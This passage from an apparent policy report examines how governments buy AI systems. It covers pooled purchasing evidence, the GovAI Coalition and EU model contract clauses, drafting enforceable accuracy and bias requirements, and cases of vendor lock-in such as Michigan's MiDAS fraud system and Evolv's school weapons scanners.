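*Procurement Centralization in the EU*, a study of Italian public contracts from 2015 to 2017, found that some administrations evaded a new requirement to buy centrally. They rushed purchases through before they lost the power to contract alone, and they split contracts into pieces too small for the requirement to apply. An AI safety rule that applied only above a cost threshold would also encourage agencies to split contracts.

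### Pooled buying of medicines

*Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) examines drug purchases by 106 countries from 2007 to 2017. It compares what a country paid for the same drug when it bought directly from manufacturers and when it bought through a pool. Some pools, such as the one run by the Global Fund (a large financier of health programs), combine orders from many countries. Others combine orders within one country.

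International pools for buying drugs lowered prices by 13 to 20%, according to UMass Amherst's *Pooled Buying Can Reduce Costs of Life-Saving Drugs, But Planning is Key*, which summarizes the published version of Wang and Zahur's study. National pools did not consistently lower prices. The Global Fund's pool also reduced delivery delays by 28%, but countries had to order earlier, and the average time from order to delivery grew by about 114 days. Countries chose how to buy, so this comparison is less reliable than one based on a change in the law, although Wang and Zahur got similar results from several other checks.

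International purchasing pools helped small buyers most, and worked best for drugs with few suppliers. *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) found that central buying by the public sector lowered prices less when supply was concentrated. Both findings can hold if a national pool is often too small to get lower prices from a few dominant suppliers and an international one is not. A pool of agencies buying police technology, where a few vendors may dominate, might therefore need members in many states.

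### What a lower price says about quality

A lower price is a clear gain only if the buyer gets the same product. Lotti and colleagues raised their estimate of Consip's direct savings to 37% after allowing for the fall in other buyers' prices, but the estimate dropped to 20% when they also controlled for brand. Part of the apparent saving therefore came from public bodies buying cheaper brands, some of which may have been of lower quality.

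A product's brand is a poor guide to service after the sale. Fana, in *Monitoring Quality in Centralised Procurement*, studied complaints about photocopiers under Consip contracts from 2001 to 2006 and found that decentralized institutions were more likely to complain. The central contracts may have suited them less, or they may have been more willing to report problems.

Buyers of medicines can check quality before they negotiate the price. The Global Fund requires products to meet international standards, and UN agencies vet potential suppliers. Health Policy Watch warns that without such checks, a focus on price can encourage substandard medicines. Wang and Zahur measured prices and delivery but not drug quality.

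If a purchasing cooperative negotiates the price of a chatbot down from $100 to $80 per employee, the vendor could accept a smaller profit or save money by testing less, and the buyer could not tell which from the invoice. The price studies show that pooling can give buyers bargaining power, but not that buyers can use it to get safer products. A cooperative that wants a bias test has to ask for one, and may have to give up some of the discount.

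### Chicken without antibiotics

In December 2014 six of the largest US school districts, including New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago, announced a joint standard for antibiotic-free chicken. The districts served nearly 2.9 million students a day and bought more than $550 million of food and supplies a year, according to *Nation’s Largest School Districts to Procure Antibiotic-Free Chicken* (2014), from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 3 million school children will no longer receive antibiotic-laced chicken* reports that an NRDC attorney hoped the districts' demand would give food makers a financial reason to change.

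There are signs that suppliers paid attention. In May 2015 the Pew Charitable Trusts and the nonprofit School Food FOCUS launched a certificate for responsible antibiotic use, aimed at suppliers that sell chicken to schools, hospitals and other institutions. Representatives of Tyson Foods, a major chicken producer, joined the launch (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2015), but their attendance doesn't show that Tyson changed its production. Restaurant chains such as McDonald's and Chick-fil-A were making similar demands at about the same time, so even if the industry did change, it would be hard to say how much the schools contributed.

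NRDC and school groups later petitioned a central buyer, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), to offer chicken raised with better antibiotic practices through the national school lunch program, arguing that this would make it more affordable and accessible. The petition suggests that the districts' own purchases had not made such chicken easy for other schools to buy.

The case is more useful as an example of how to verify a requirement that buyers cannot check themselves. A school cook cannot tell whether a chicken was given antibiotics, just as a city employee cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether the vendor trains on residents' data. Food Safety News' *Largest School Districts Going With Antibiotic-Free Chicken* reports that the districts required suppliers to take part in a USDA verification program. An outside body could similarly inspect an AI vendor's records, but it would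 have to return regularly because software can change after delivery. Producers can also keep certified chickens separate from the rest, so a supplier could satisfy the schools without changing what it sells to supermarkets. Similarly, an AI vendor can turn off training on customer data for one city without changing its practice for other customers.

### The nearest study of AI

The Californian building study would be difficult to repeat for AI. Architects and contractors work mostly within a region, so distant cities without a policy can serve as a comparison group. But many AI vendors sell one product nationwide. If a clause in one city's contract led a vendor to improve the product for everyone, the comparison cities would benefit too, and the study would find no difference. Researchers would instead need to compare vendors that sell to many of the cities adopting the clause with vendors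 that sell to few of them, before and after adoption.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares innovation, not safety, among Chinese facial recognition companies that won public security contracts. It classifies the contracts by how much surveillance video the local agency could collect. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more data went on to develop significantly more commercial AI software than companies whose contracts offered little. Yang suggested in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that this happens because a company can use one algorithm in several settings at once.

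The study shows that a public contract can change what an AI vendor sells to other customers. But the change came from access to government data, not from a condition the buyer imposed. A clause forbidding training on residents' data would remove the benefit of that access, so the vendors that gain most from public data have the most reason to resist such a clause.

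## Model contract clauses and what they ask of vendors

In 2023 San José's Digital Privacy Team asked companies how their products used data and protected privacy, and the companies hesitated to answer. Staff in other governments had the same trouble, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's web page on its history. About 50 agencies first met in early November 2023. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) gives an example of the problem, in which an agency was comparing bids for translation software and one vendor declared its accuracy figure proprietary.

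On March 13, 2024, the coalition published free templates, including the AI FactSheet and a vendor agreement. The agreement consists of model clauses that an agency can insert into its own contracts. Common clauses could provide the shared wording that reduced the number of agencies needed to influence a vendor from 1,250 to 250 in the simple model earlier. For that to work, agencies have to use the clauses, and the wording has to commit vendors to something an agency can check.

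The coalition has grown quickly, although published figures for its size differ. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) reports over 150 member governments, representing 100 million Americans, in March 2024. Slides from the GovAI Coalition (2025) give more than 850 agencies and 2,500 individual members as of August 2025. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives over 600 public-sector organizations, which is probably an older count. *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* (Macasero, 2026) reports at least 900 agencies and more than 3,000 members, some of them in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain. Even if all 900 agencies were US local governments, they would make up only about 1% of all US local governments, though they include some of the largest cities.

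In 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to pay for the change. Macasero reports that obtaining federal nonprofit status should take about nine months. Board members will serve as individuals, and no city will have a reserved seat. The coalition also plans to earn money from paid events, training and private-sector sponsorships. If the sponsors include AI vendors, the coalition will rely for part of its funding on the companies whose conduct its clauses are meant to change.

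### The vendor agreement, clause by clause

The vendor agreement is an addendum that an agency attaches to an RFP or a purchase contract. It has a section on risk and incidents, followed by ten provisions. The District of Columbia's procurement handbook includes a version with the same ten provisions and four more on data. Everett used nearly the same wording in a two-year, $460,000 contract with Govstream in July 2026 (City of Everett, *Govstream Service Agreement*, 2026).

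Both versions override any conflicting license terms, so a vendor cannot use its standard terms of service to cancel a duty. Both also treat a failure to comply as a material breach, which normally allows the other side to end the contract.

The AI disclosure clause requires the vendor to notify residents or users in writing that they are dealing with AI, but only if the agency asks. It is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether the notice is there. A related clause requires the vendor to explain how the system produces its outputs, including the sources of its training data and the factors that influence its decisions. This is harder to enforce because a vendor can claim to comply by giving a general account of how language models work.

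The District's version includes Everett's duties on error monitoring and bias evidence and adds a duty to report accuracy. Neither version sets a minimum accuracy or defines what it means for bias to be "effectively managed." An agency could act against a vendor that sent no evidence, but it would have much more trouble acting against one that sent a weak report, because it would have to argue about what effective management means. Two other clauses are more concrete. They require that a person be able to override the system's outputs and that the vendor promptly tell the agency when it discovers a violation.

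The audit clause lets the agency inspect relevant work processes, services and documents. The vendor has to provide the paperwork and make staff available at no extra cost, and Everett's version requires the vendor to keep records for at least seven years after final payment. The agency can therefore check a vendor's claims without going to court. But the clause does not expressly mention access to the model or its training data, and a small city may have nobody who could carry out the audit.

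The incident clause is the strongest part of the agreement. A complaint that alleges harm or near harm can count as an incident. If the agency asks, the vendor must investigate, report its findings promptly and immediately stop using the system in its work for the agency. If the agency decides, "in its sole discretion," that the vendor has not resolved the problem, the vendor has 10 days to fix it in the District and 30 in Everett, according to the City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*. The vendor must then show that the system works or concede that it is unsuitable. Because the agency decides, its staff do not first have to prove a particular error rate.

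Agency staff still have to notice problems. The coalition's incident response plan, which the City of San José hosts, lists warning signs such as declining accuracy or the discovery that a vendor has trained a public AI model on the agency's confidential data.

The use of agency data for training gets little attention. The coalition's 2024 guide leaves data privacy out of the vendor agreement and refers agencies to a separate privacy addendum. The District of Columbia filled part of the gap by forbidding the vendor to use the District's data for any purpose that the contract does not expressly authorize. This should rule out training a product for other customers, but a clause that named training would leave less room for dispute. The vendor must also return or delete the data when the contract ends, but deleting the files does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Unauthorized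 training is also hard to detect from outside, so the agency would depend on its right to audit the vendor.

Only the FactSheet clause requires vendors to announce changes to their systems. In the District, the vendor attests that its FactSheet is accurate and must update it every year and within 30 days of any substantive change to the system. The District may terminate the contract if the new answers make the system unusable for its purposes. But a vendor could replace the model and update the form four weeks later, after thousands of residents had used the new version. Everett's list includes nine of the ten requirements but omits the FactSheet clause, so it doesn't require vendors to announce updates at all.

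The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a set of contract terms for US criminal justice agencies, is stricter about changes. It recommends contracts that require notice of any system change and a new validation after each update, and let the agency refuse updates that alter the level of risk. A police department might get these terms from a vendor that installs software on the department's own servers. A vendor that runs one online version for all its customers would find it much harder to keep one customer on the old model.

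The liability clause requires the vendor to indemnify the agency, which means paying for its legal defense and any damages if a third party sues over the AI system. The District's version applies even if the District's own negligence contributed to the harm. The Council on Criminal Justice would also have the clause explicitly cover civil rights violations. An indemnity this broad gives a vendor a financial reason to test its product, but only if the vendor has money to lose. Eight of the nine vendor employees Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with 50 or fewer staff, and one large discrimination judgment could exceed what such a company is worth. The clause also covers only third-party claims, so an agency that had to recheck thousands of wrong decisions would need to recover that cost as damages for breach.

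### The FactSheet as an instrument

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 questions, which vendors answer in their own words. The coalition based it heavily on an earlier form from IBM Research and compares it to a nutrition label. It begins with the system's purpose, training data, test data and type of model. Later questions cover performance, bias, the conditions in which the system does badly, and the data protection rules it follows. A closing questionnaire covers monitoring, accessibility and how an agency can report a problem.

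Some of the questions are well designed. Vendors have to state which biases the tool exhibits, which assumes it has some, so answering "none" looks evasive. They also have to state what kinds of errors the system makes, whether a customer can stay on an old version of the model, and whether anyone has studied its accuracy or bias. The agency can ask to see any such study.

The main weakness of the GovAI Coalition form is that vendors choose which performance metrics to report, along with how well the system currently does on them. One translation vendor could report how often professional translators approved its output, while a competitor could report how satisfied its customers were. The agency could not tell from these answers which product was better. The form has no pass mark, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that the coalition's own review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete.

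Open questions suit a form that has to cover both pothole cameras and chatbots. They also take little effort to answer, and a vendor can send the same document to hundreds of agencies. But one version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warns vendors that their answers may become public, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they admit.

The FactSheet and the vendor agreement work best together, because the attestation in the agreement makes a false answer on the FactSheet a breach of contract. An agency that omits either the FactSheet or the attestation loses most of this benefit.

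### From Amsterdam to the EU

Europe's best-known model clauses, the EU's, also began with a city. Their starting point was the standard clauses Amsterdam wrote for its purchases of algorithmic systems. A draft of the EU clauses came out in April 2023 and a revised version in September. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes the current set, which has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. The high-risk category comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act and includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Amsterdam's text thus reached buyers across Europe without the city having to threaten to withhold business from any vendor.

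Public bodies can choose whether to use the European Commission's model clauses. The full version, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is a working document without official status and is more detailed than the coalition's agreement. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds that the parties set in advance, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The system must keep automatic logs, and staff must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people the buyer will use it on.

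| Duty | Washington, DC, addendum | EU full version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Report accuracy; no minimum level | Meet the levels in an annex that the buyer fills in |
| Agency data | No use beyond what the contract authorizes | No use beyond performing the contract, unless an annex allows it; evidence of destruction on request |
| Changes | Update the FactSheet within 30 days | Update documents and reassess the system after a substantial modification |
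| Audit | At no extra cost to the agency | Once a year or after a substantial modification; the buyer pays its auditor, and also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a failure |
| Failure to comply | Material breach; 10 days to fix an incident | Supplier in default if it misses a reasonable deadline after an audit |
| Claims by outsiders | Supplier covers almost all claims | Supplier covers intellectual property, data protection and similar claims |

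The EU text also has gaps. The annex on accuracy consists of a single instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." A city that leaves it blank, or writes "high," has a contract that lacks the most important figure, a measurable accuracy requirement. The supplier also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and assesses whether the system conforms to the clauses. This is close to the arrangement that Sanchez-Graells criticized, in which vendors set a benchmark and then grade themselves. The audit clause partly remedies this, because the buyer can send an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. Publication would also help other buyers of the same product, including those that never paid for an audit.

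The April 2023 draft contained no terms on payment, intellectual property or liability because buyers were supposed to attach it to a contract that already had them (European Commission, 2023). Fitting the draft to that contract takes legal skill. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the March 2025 update "really minor" and finds that the new commentary does little to help buyers make the clauses work. The light version covers similar topics, including transparency, risk management and human oversight, and buyers can adapt it to less risky purchases. A city buying an ordinary office chatbot would probably start with the light version.

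The engineering association IEEE has a standard for government purchases of AI, IEEE 3119-2025, that gives the buyer a process to follow instead of contract language. The process runs from defining the problem and evaluating vendors to monitoring the contract. It could help a city decide what to write in the EU's empty annex, but a vendor has no duties under the standard unless the city writes its findings into the contract.

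### Turning a vague duty into an enforceable one

Suppose a city's housing office wants software that flags applications for rent assistance as possibly fraudulent. Staff worry that the software will wrongly flag Spanish speakers more often than English speakers, so they add a clause:

> The Vendor shall provide appropriate information on the accuracy of the system across demographic groups.

The vendor could satisfy this requirement with two-year-old test results from another city, broken down by age instead of language. Even a test on the right applicants could mislead if the vendor reported only the overall error rate. For example, if the software wrongly flagged 48 of 1,600 legitimate applications in English and 48 of 400 in Spanish, the error rates would be 3% and 12%. The overall rate of 4.8% would hide that fourfold difference.

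An enforceable version could read:

> The Vendor shall run the system on the City's test set of legitimate applications at least 30 days before launch, and again before any new version of the model goes live. The test set contains at least 400 applications from each language group in Schedule 1. The Vendor shall report the percentage of applications in each group that the system wrongly flags. If this exceeds 5% in any group, the City may withhold the monthly fee until a repeat test meets the limit, and may terminate without penalty after 60 days.

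The metric is now the false positive rate, the share of legitimate applications that the software flags. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* suggests asking vendors whether their false positive or false negative rate is higher. False positives do the most direct harm here because they delay help to people who qualify for it. But software that never flagged anyone would have a false positive rate of zero, so the city needs a second requirement, such as catching at least 70% of a set of known fraud cases.

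The dataset belongs to the city, so the vendor cannot choose an easy one. The dataset also has to be large enough to show whether the vendor meets the limit. If the true rate in a group is 5%, a test on 400 applications will usually give a result between about 3% and 7%, but a test on 50 could give anything from 0 to 12%. Even with 400, a vendor that wants to pass reliably has to aim well below 5%. The city could base the limit on how often its own staff wrongly suspect applicants today.

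The date prevents the vendor from reporting after the harm has occurred, and ties each new test to an update. The consequence is modest, but a city can apply it without a lawsuit. If termination were the only remedy, staff who depended on the software would be reluctant to end the contract.

By this measure, the coalition's agreement attaches strong consequences to vague duties. It lists possible metrics but no dataset or threshold. The EU text requires a threshold but leaves the buyer to set it. Leaving it open is understandable, since no single number would suit both a fraud detector and a translation tool. Still, a common clause could specify the test method and leave only the threshold and the data to each city. Vendors would then build one testing procedure and reuse it, which should cost far less than designing a new test for each customer.

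### The case for common clauses, and how far agencies use them

The templates save agencies drafting time. Members of the coalition's working groups spent hundreds of hours on the first ones, mostly outside their normal jobs. A town with one part-time lawyer could not have done that work, but it can now download the templates. Vendors also save time if they can fill in one form for many customers.

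Polsky and Doty, one of whom worked for San José on AI, go further and argue that technology companies cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions, so they have an interest in common standards. They are probably right about the underlying model, which is expensive to build twice, but the argument is less convincing for settings such as data retention, which a vendor can change for one customer.

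Common clauses have no effect on purchases below a cost threshold, when an employee just accepts the vendor's terms. For off-the-shelf products, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public buyers, *Contract clauses*, recommends comparing the vendor's standard license with the agency's requirements to find the gaps. It also warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

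Another problem is that agencies adopt the agreement selectively, and the coalition has contributed to this. Early slides from the GovAI Coalition describe the agreement as standard language for every member, meant to give agencies "more teeth." But in its published guide, the coalition tells each agency's legal, procurement and IT staff to customize the text. Agencies have good reasons to do so, but cuts can weaken the agreement, as with Everett's missing FactSheet clause. Competing standards could also divide buyers. In July 2026 GovRAMP, which runs a security program for vendors to state and local governments, published its own disclosure form, the *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026). Filling in two forms is a minor burden, but two expensive testing standards would split buyers' demand.

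Some weak wording has already spread. The District and Everett both require that bias be "effectively managed," a requirement that will be hard to enforce in either place.

The FactSheet's adoption is much better documented than the agreement's. Kuehnert and colleagues report that more than 300 public-sector organizations use the form, and that vendors must complete it to join the coalition. The coalition aimed to have 200 FactSheets in its shared registry by March 2025, but had a little over 50 that August. Vendors may also send forms directly to agencies, so the registry probably understates their use.

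The District's addendum and Everett's contract show that governments have adopted the vendor agreement's text and that at least one vendor has signed it. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed contracts that include it. By August 2025, members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts to the coalition, and Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* lets agencies search for AI contracts to copy or join. Those contracts do not necessarily contain the coalition's clauses, but the hub could spread the clauses quickly if the most popular contracts did.

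Model clauses may also be coming into use beyond the buyers they were written for. Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, says the EU text is "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts, though this is one attorney's opinion rather than a measure of how many contracts use it. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* compares the full and light versions for American lawyers, who have no obligation to use either. If private companies adopt such clauses, vendors will face the same demands from customers with far larger budgets than a city's.

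## Signed contracts and cases of vendor lock-in

US states have signed hundreds of AI contracts, but few seem to contain the duties in the model clauses. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Boilerplate, meaning standard clauses that appear in contracts of all kinds, made up 77% of the provisions. Transparency provisions, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity provisions 3.0%, and fairness and accountability provisions, which include bias testing, 2.4%.

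### Counting provisions

These percentages are hard to judge on their own, because any contract needs clauses on payment, insurance and delays. The contracts in this sample average about 18 provisions each, so a single fairness clause would make up about 6% of a typical contract. Fairness and accountability account for about 91 of the 3,771 provisions, so at most about 91 contracts have such a clause and at least about 124 have none.

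| Type of provision | Share of all provisions | Approximate number | Contracts with none, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5.3% | 200 | 15 of 215 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 | 102 of 215 |
| Fairness and accountability | 2.4% | 91 | 124 of 215 |

The true numbers in the last column are probably higher, since lawyers who add one clause on bias are likely to add others.

Counting provisions also gives a vague promise to manage bias the same weight as a duty to pass a test on the city's own data before launch. Kim and Kesari class indemnification as boilerplate, but it matters for safety because it can make a vendor pay when its AI harms someone. The 77% figure therefore overstates how much of these contracts is irrelevant to safety, and the other figures don't measure how strong the relevant clauses are.

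The memo's summary refers to an analysis of "thousands" of state AI contracts, but the percentages come from the 215 contracts. Kim and Kesari identified just over 1,000 AI contracts in the three states, and only the provisions number in the thousands. All the contracts are state contracts. Cities and school districts may do better or worse, and they make many small purchases without negotiating a contract.

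Private companies do not seem to do much better. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that terms specific to AI were rare in a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the beginning of 2023. The inexperience of government buyers therefore probably does not fully explain the gaps in state contracts. A city asking for a bias test also cannot assume that a vendor's corporate customers have already asked for one.

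### How one state's wording spreads

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington, DC, has assembled a larger collection. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) lists 621 state contracts that EPIC found through contract databases and public records requests. The sample is not representative. Of the 47 agencies that Fergusson names as recipients of requests, 21 provided no relevant documents, including Michigan's unemployment agency. EPIC also defines AI broadly, counting any system that automates a process or aids a human decision, even a simple program that works like a flowchart.

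Kim and Kesari calculate that states negotiated more than four in five of these contracts, about 500, through NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative purchasing program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. One lead state negotiates a master agreement with the vendor, and agencies in states that join the agreement buy under its terms. A joining state can change some terms in an addendum if it knows which changes it wants.

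Fergusson's list repeats some entries across states. Aisera's chatbots appear under both Alabama and Alaska at an estimated $2,372,080, and an identity-checking tool from LexisNexis appears under both at $17,079.43. Alaska's entries name Utah's purchasing division as the lead state. For agreements without a fixed total, EPIC estimated a maximum price by assuming that each participating state bought the vendor's full range. These entries show what a state could buy under the master agreement, but it may have bought much less or nothing. The summary page for EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) calls the total of over $720 million a "possible market reach."

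Aisera's agreement bars the vendor from accessing an agency's data except for a few purposes, such as running the data center or fixing technical problems. Fergusson considers this clause strong on its face but incomplete, because an AI system also produces new data by drawing inferences about people, and the clause does not settle who owns those inferences. The product is available to 40 states through NASPO ValuePoint, so all 40 start from an agreement with this omission. Illinois's contract with Thomson Reuters, by contrast, gives the state ownership of everything the vendor creates under it, which appears to cover inferences.

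Hundreds of formally separate buyers thus already share contract wording that most of them never negotiated. This is the common wording required in the simple model described earlier, but it can change a vendor's practices only if it contains a demand, such as an annual bias test. If Utah wrote such a demand into a master agreement, it could also cover local agencies that use the same cooperative, such as Sacramento.

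Fergusson argues that AI needs individual oversight that a cooperative agreement cannot provide, and that agencies should return to competitive bidding with specific protective terms. His argument is convincing for a system that decides who gets benefits, because each state has its own rules and its own population to test the system on. It is weaker for a standard office chatbot, because a small town bidding alone would probably end up with the vendor's own terms. Kim and Kesari would keep the cooperative agreement and improve its wording. They propose that NASPO convene a group of states to write model AI clauses, which they think would take less than a year.

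Cooperative agreements matter less for the largest systems. They make up most of the contracts, but Fergusson values them at over $184 million, about a quarter of the total. Some of the largest contracts were emergency purchases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the consulting firm Deloitte signed contracts worth over $410 million with at least eight states for its unemployment claims system, without competitive bidding.

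The contracts in EPIC's collection last seven years on average, according to Kim and Kesari, and some run for a decade or more. Because so many are master agreements, the average probably reflects how long an offer stays open as much as how long any one agency is committed. Long contracts for large custom systems, though, usually do commit the agency.

### Michigan's unemployment system

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to modernize its benefits system and detect fraud automatically. The agency paid Fast Enterprises $47 million to build and operate the software. Fergusson describes several serious errors. MiDAS flagged people for fraud if they left a field blank, and it miscalculated applicants' incomes. Anyone who disputed a finding received a questionnaire already filled in with answers that would get them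 flagged again.

The contract let the state audit the vendor's data privacy and security at the state's expense. Such an audit could have found a badly protected database, but it would not have tested whether the fraud accusations were correct.

The agency said in the fall of 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review released in December 2016 found that 93% of the system's fraud determinations were wrong. U.S. Representative Sander Levin of Michigan told Michigan Public (2016) that the state should reexamine every automated case. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan.

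Published figures for MiDAS differ. Kim and Kesari put the number of people falsely accused at more than 34,000 in one passage and 40,000 in another, and the value of the original contract at both $47 million and $52 million. Bridge Michigan and Fergusson both put the number accused at about 40,000, and Fergusson puts the contract at $47 million. Kim and Kesari also say the debacle cost over $125 million across two contracts, but that sum includes the replacement system, which the state would eventually have needed anyway.

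Kim and Kesari call the 93% figure a false positive rate, which normally means the share of honest people whom a system accuses, but the state's review measured the share of accusations that were wrong. Suppose that 100,000 people file honest claims and a system accuses 1,000 people of fraud, 930 of them wrongly. Its false positive rate is 0.93%, even though 93% of its accusations are wrong. This system would meet the 5% limit in the previous section's housing example. When fraud is rare, a contract also needs a limit on the share of accusations that are wrong.

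Lawsuits and public pressure stopped the fully automated fraud findings within about four years. The state did not finish replacing the software until November 2026, although it probably had a legal right to end the contract much sooner. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *IT Contracting* (2026) explains that standard language in the state's IT contracts lets it terminate them at any time, for any reason. If the MiDAS contract had the same language, the state kept the software because paying unemployment benefits without it would have been difficult.

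In *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a reply to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency blamed an aging system and "vendor dependence" for its slow response to rule changes. After a court ordered the state to halt certain collections from claimants, for example, the agency spent most of a year working with the vendor's developers and others on the necessary changes, which affected more than 1.8 million people. An agency this dependent on its vendor has little leverage to insist on a bias test.

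Michigan began looking for a replacement in July 2021. In April 2023 it signed a ten-year contract with Deloitte for an estimated $78 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency predicted that the system would be fully operational in two years (*New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). By December 2023 the state had sent Deloitte a corrective action plan, according to a timeline that two state officials presented to legislators (Clark and Gleason, *UIA Replacement Project*, 2025). The employer part of the system went live in February 2026 and the benefits part on November 9, according to the agency's *General MiUI Questions*. Kim and Kesari date the replacement to 2022, but by then the state had chosen Deloitte but not yet signed the contract.

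During the final switch to the new vendor, the agency shut its website, phone services and local offices for a week while staff moved claimants' records, and it warned that some payments might be late (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). People also lost the option of filing new claims by phone (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). A county replacing its benefits or jail software might face similar disruption, though a city replacing an office chatbot would not.

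The buyer ended this impasse itself by paying for another system, a process that took more than five years from the start of its search. It is now three and a half years into a ten-year contract with a new vendor that would be just as hard to replace. Kim and Kesari argue that agencies often react to a failed AI system by signing longer contracts with better-known companies. Michigan is their only detailed example, so this may not be a general pattern, but an agency would understandably want an established vendor after a scandal.

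The new contract improves on the old one in at least one way, by requiring Deloitte to deposit its source code and documentation with an escrow agent, an independent party that can check at the state's request whether the deposited code matches the software in use. Fergusson sees this as a path toward better audits. But Kim and Kesari find that neither contract had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits of performance. Access to code does not fill that gap, because code can match its specification and still lead to false accusations if the specification treats a blank field as a sign of fraud.

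### Secret formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

A state agency in Idaho used a vendor's formula to allocate benefits and refused to disclose it, saying it was the vendor's trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, attorneys from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho convinced a federal court that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required the state to share information about how its assessment tool worked. The ruling did not depend on what the contract said about secrecy.

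Agencies elsewhere can use such a ruling in negotiations. A benefits office, for example, can tell a vendor that it cannot safely use a tool whose results it cannot explain in court. This argument is stronger than a general wish for transparency, but it applies only to decisions that affect someone's legal rights, so it would not help a city that wanted error figures for software that finds potholes.

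Arkansas began using an assessment tool called ARIA in 2019 for a Medicaid program that pays for care at home. Three disabled residents had their benefits reduced or eliminated, although their health had not improved. They argued that the state had failed to give them adequate written notice and a hearing. They did not directly challenge the tool's results, partly because information about it was hard to obtain. Fergusson reports that they won in court and received a $500,000 settlement from the state.

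Courts again acted where the buyer had not, but this put indirect pressure on the vendor at best. The state paid the settlement, and the dispute was about the state's notices and hearings rather than the tool's accuracy. An indemnity clause could shift the cost of such a settlement to the vendor. Kim and Kesari add that Arkansas could not explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits, so a disclosure order might have helped little there unless it also covered the vendor.

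Some contracts, by design, prevent the agency from seeing how the product works. The District of Columbia's housing authority pays the company RentGrow for each tenant screening, including $18 for a national criminal records check. Because the authority buys reports and not software, it has no direct access to the process that produces them and no easy way to investigate whether they are biased. Arizona, by contrast, developed its own benefits platform, keeps it in the state's cloud environment and pays Accenture, an IT services company, to maintain it and train state staff. Arizona can therefore inspect the platform, and could in principle hire another company to maintain it without replacing it. The state still depends heavily on Accenture, and this one contract makes Accenture the third-largest vendor by contract value in EPIC's collection.

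### School weapons scanners on multi-year terms

Schools bought scanners from Evolv to find weapons without stopping every student who carried a laptop or a water bottle. Evolv marketed the scanners as using AI to do this. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, accused the company of making false claims about what the scanners could detect. The FTC's complaint cited a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student.

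The schools' contracts generally committed them for several years. A district that lost confidence in the scanners after a few months could stop using them, but it would still owe the remaining payments unless its contract allowed early termination. A district could in principle have sued over the marketing claims, but few would find that worthwhile for a handful of scanners, especially without technical evidence of what the company knew.

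An FTC settlement broke the impasse. It required Evolv to let certain school customers cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and it barred the company from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons. The ban protected every future customer, which a single district's contract could not have done. But the settlement did not require Evolv to make its scanner more accurate, so schools that kept their contracts had better information but much the same product.

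A district could test the scanners before committing to a long contract. The agreement could give the school 60 days to run them with its own students' bags and a set of test objects, then let it leave without penalty if the scanners missed more than an agreed number of those objects. The FTC obtained a right to cancel for only some buyers, but a clause like this could be written into every buyer's contract.

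### Bundled police equipment

Axon sells Tasers, police body cameras, online storage for camera footage, and an AI tool that drafts police reports. It offers plans that combine several of these products under one contract, which makes each product harder to replace. A police department that wants to replace only its cameras, perhaps because another company offers better privacy settings, may lose a discount on everything else if it leaves the bundle. It also has to consider what will happen to years of stored evidence.

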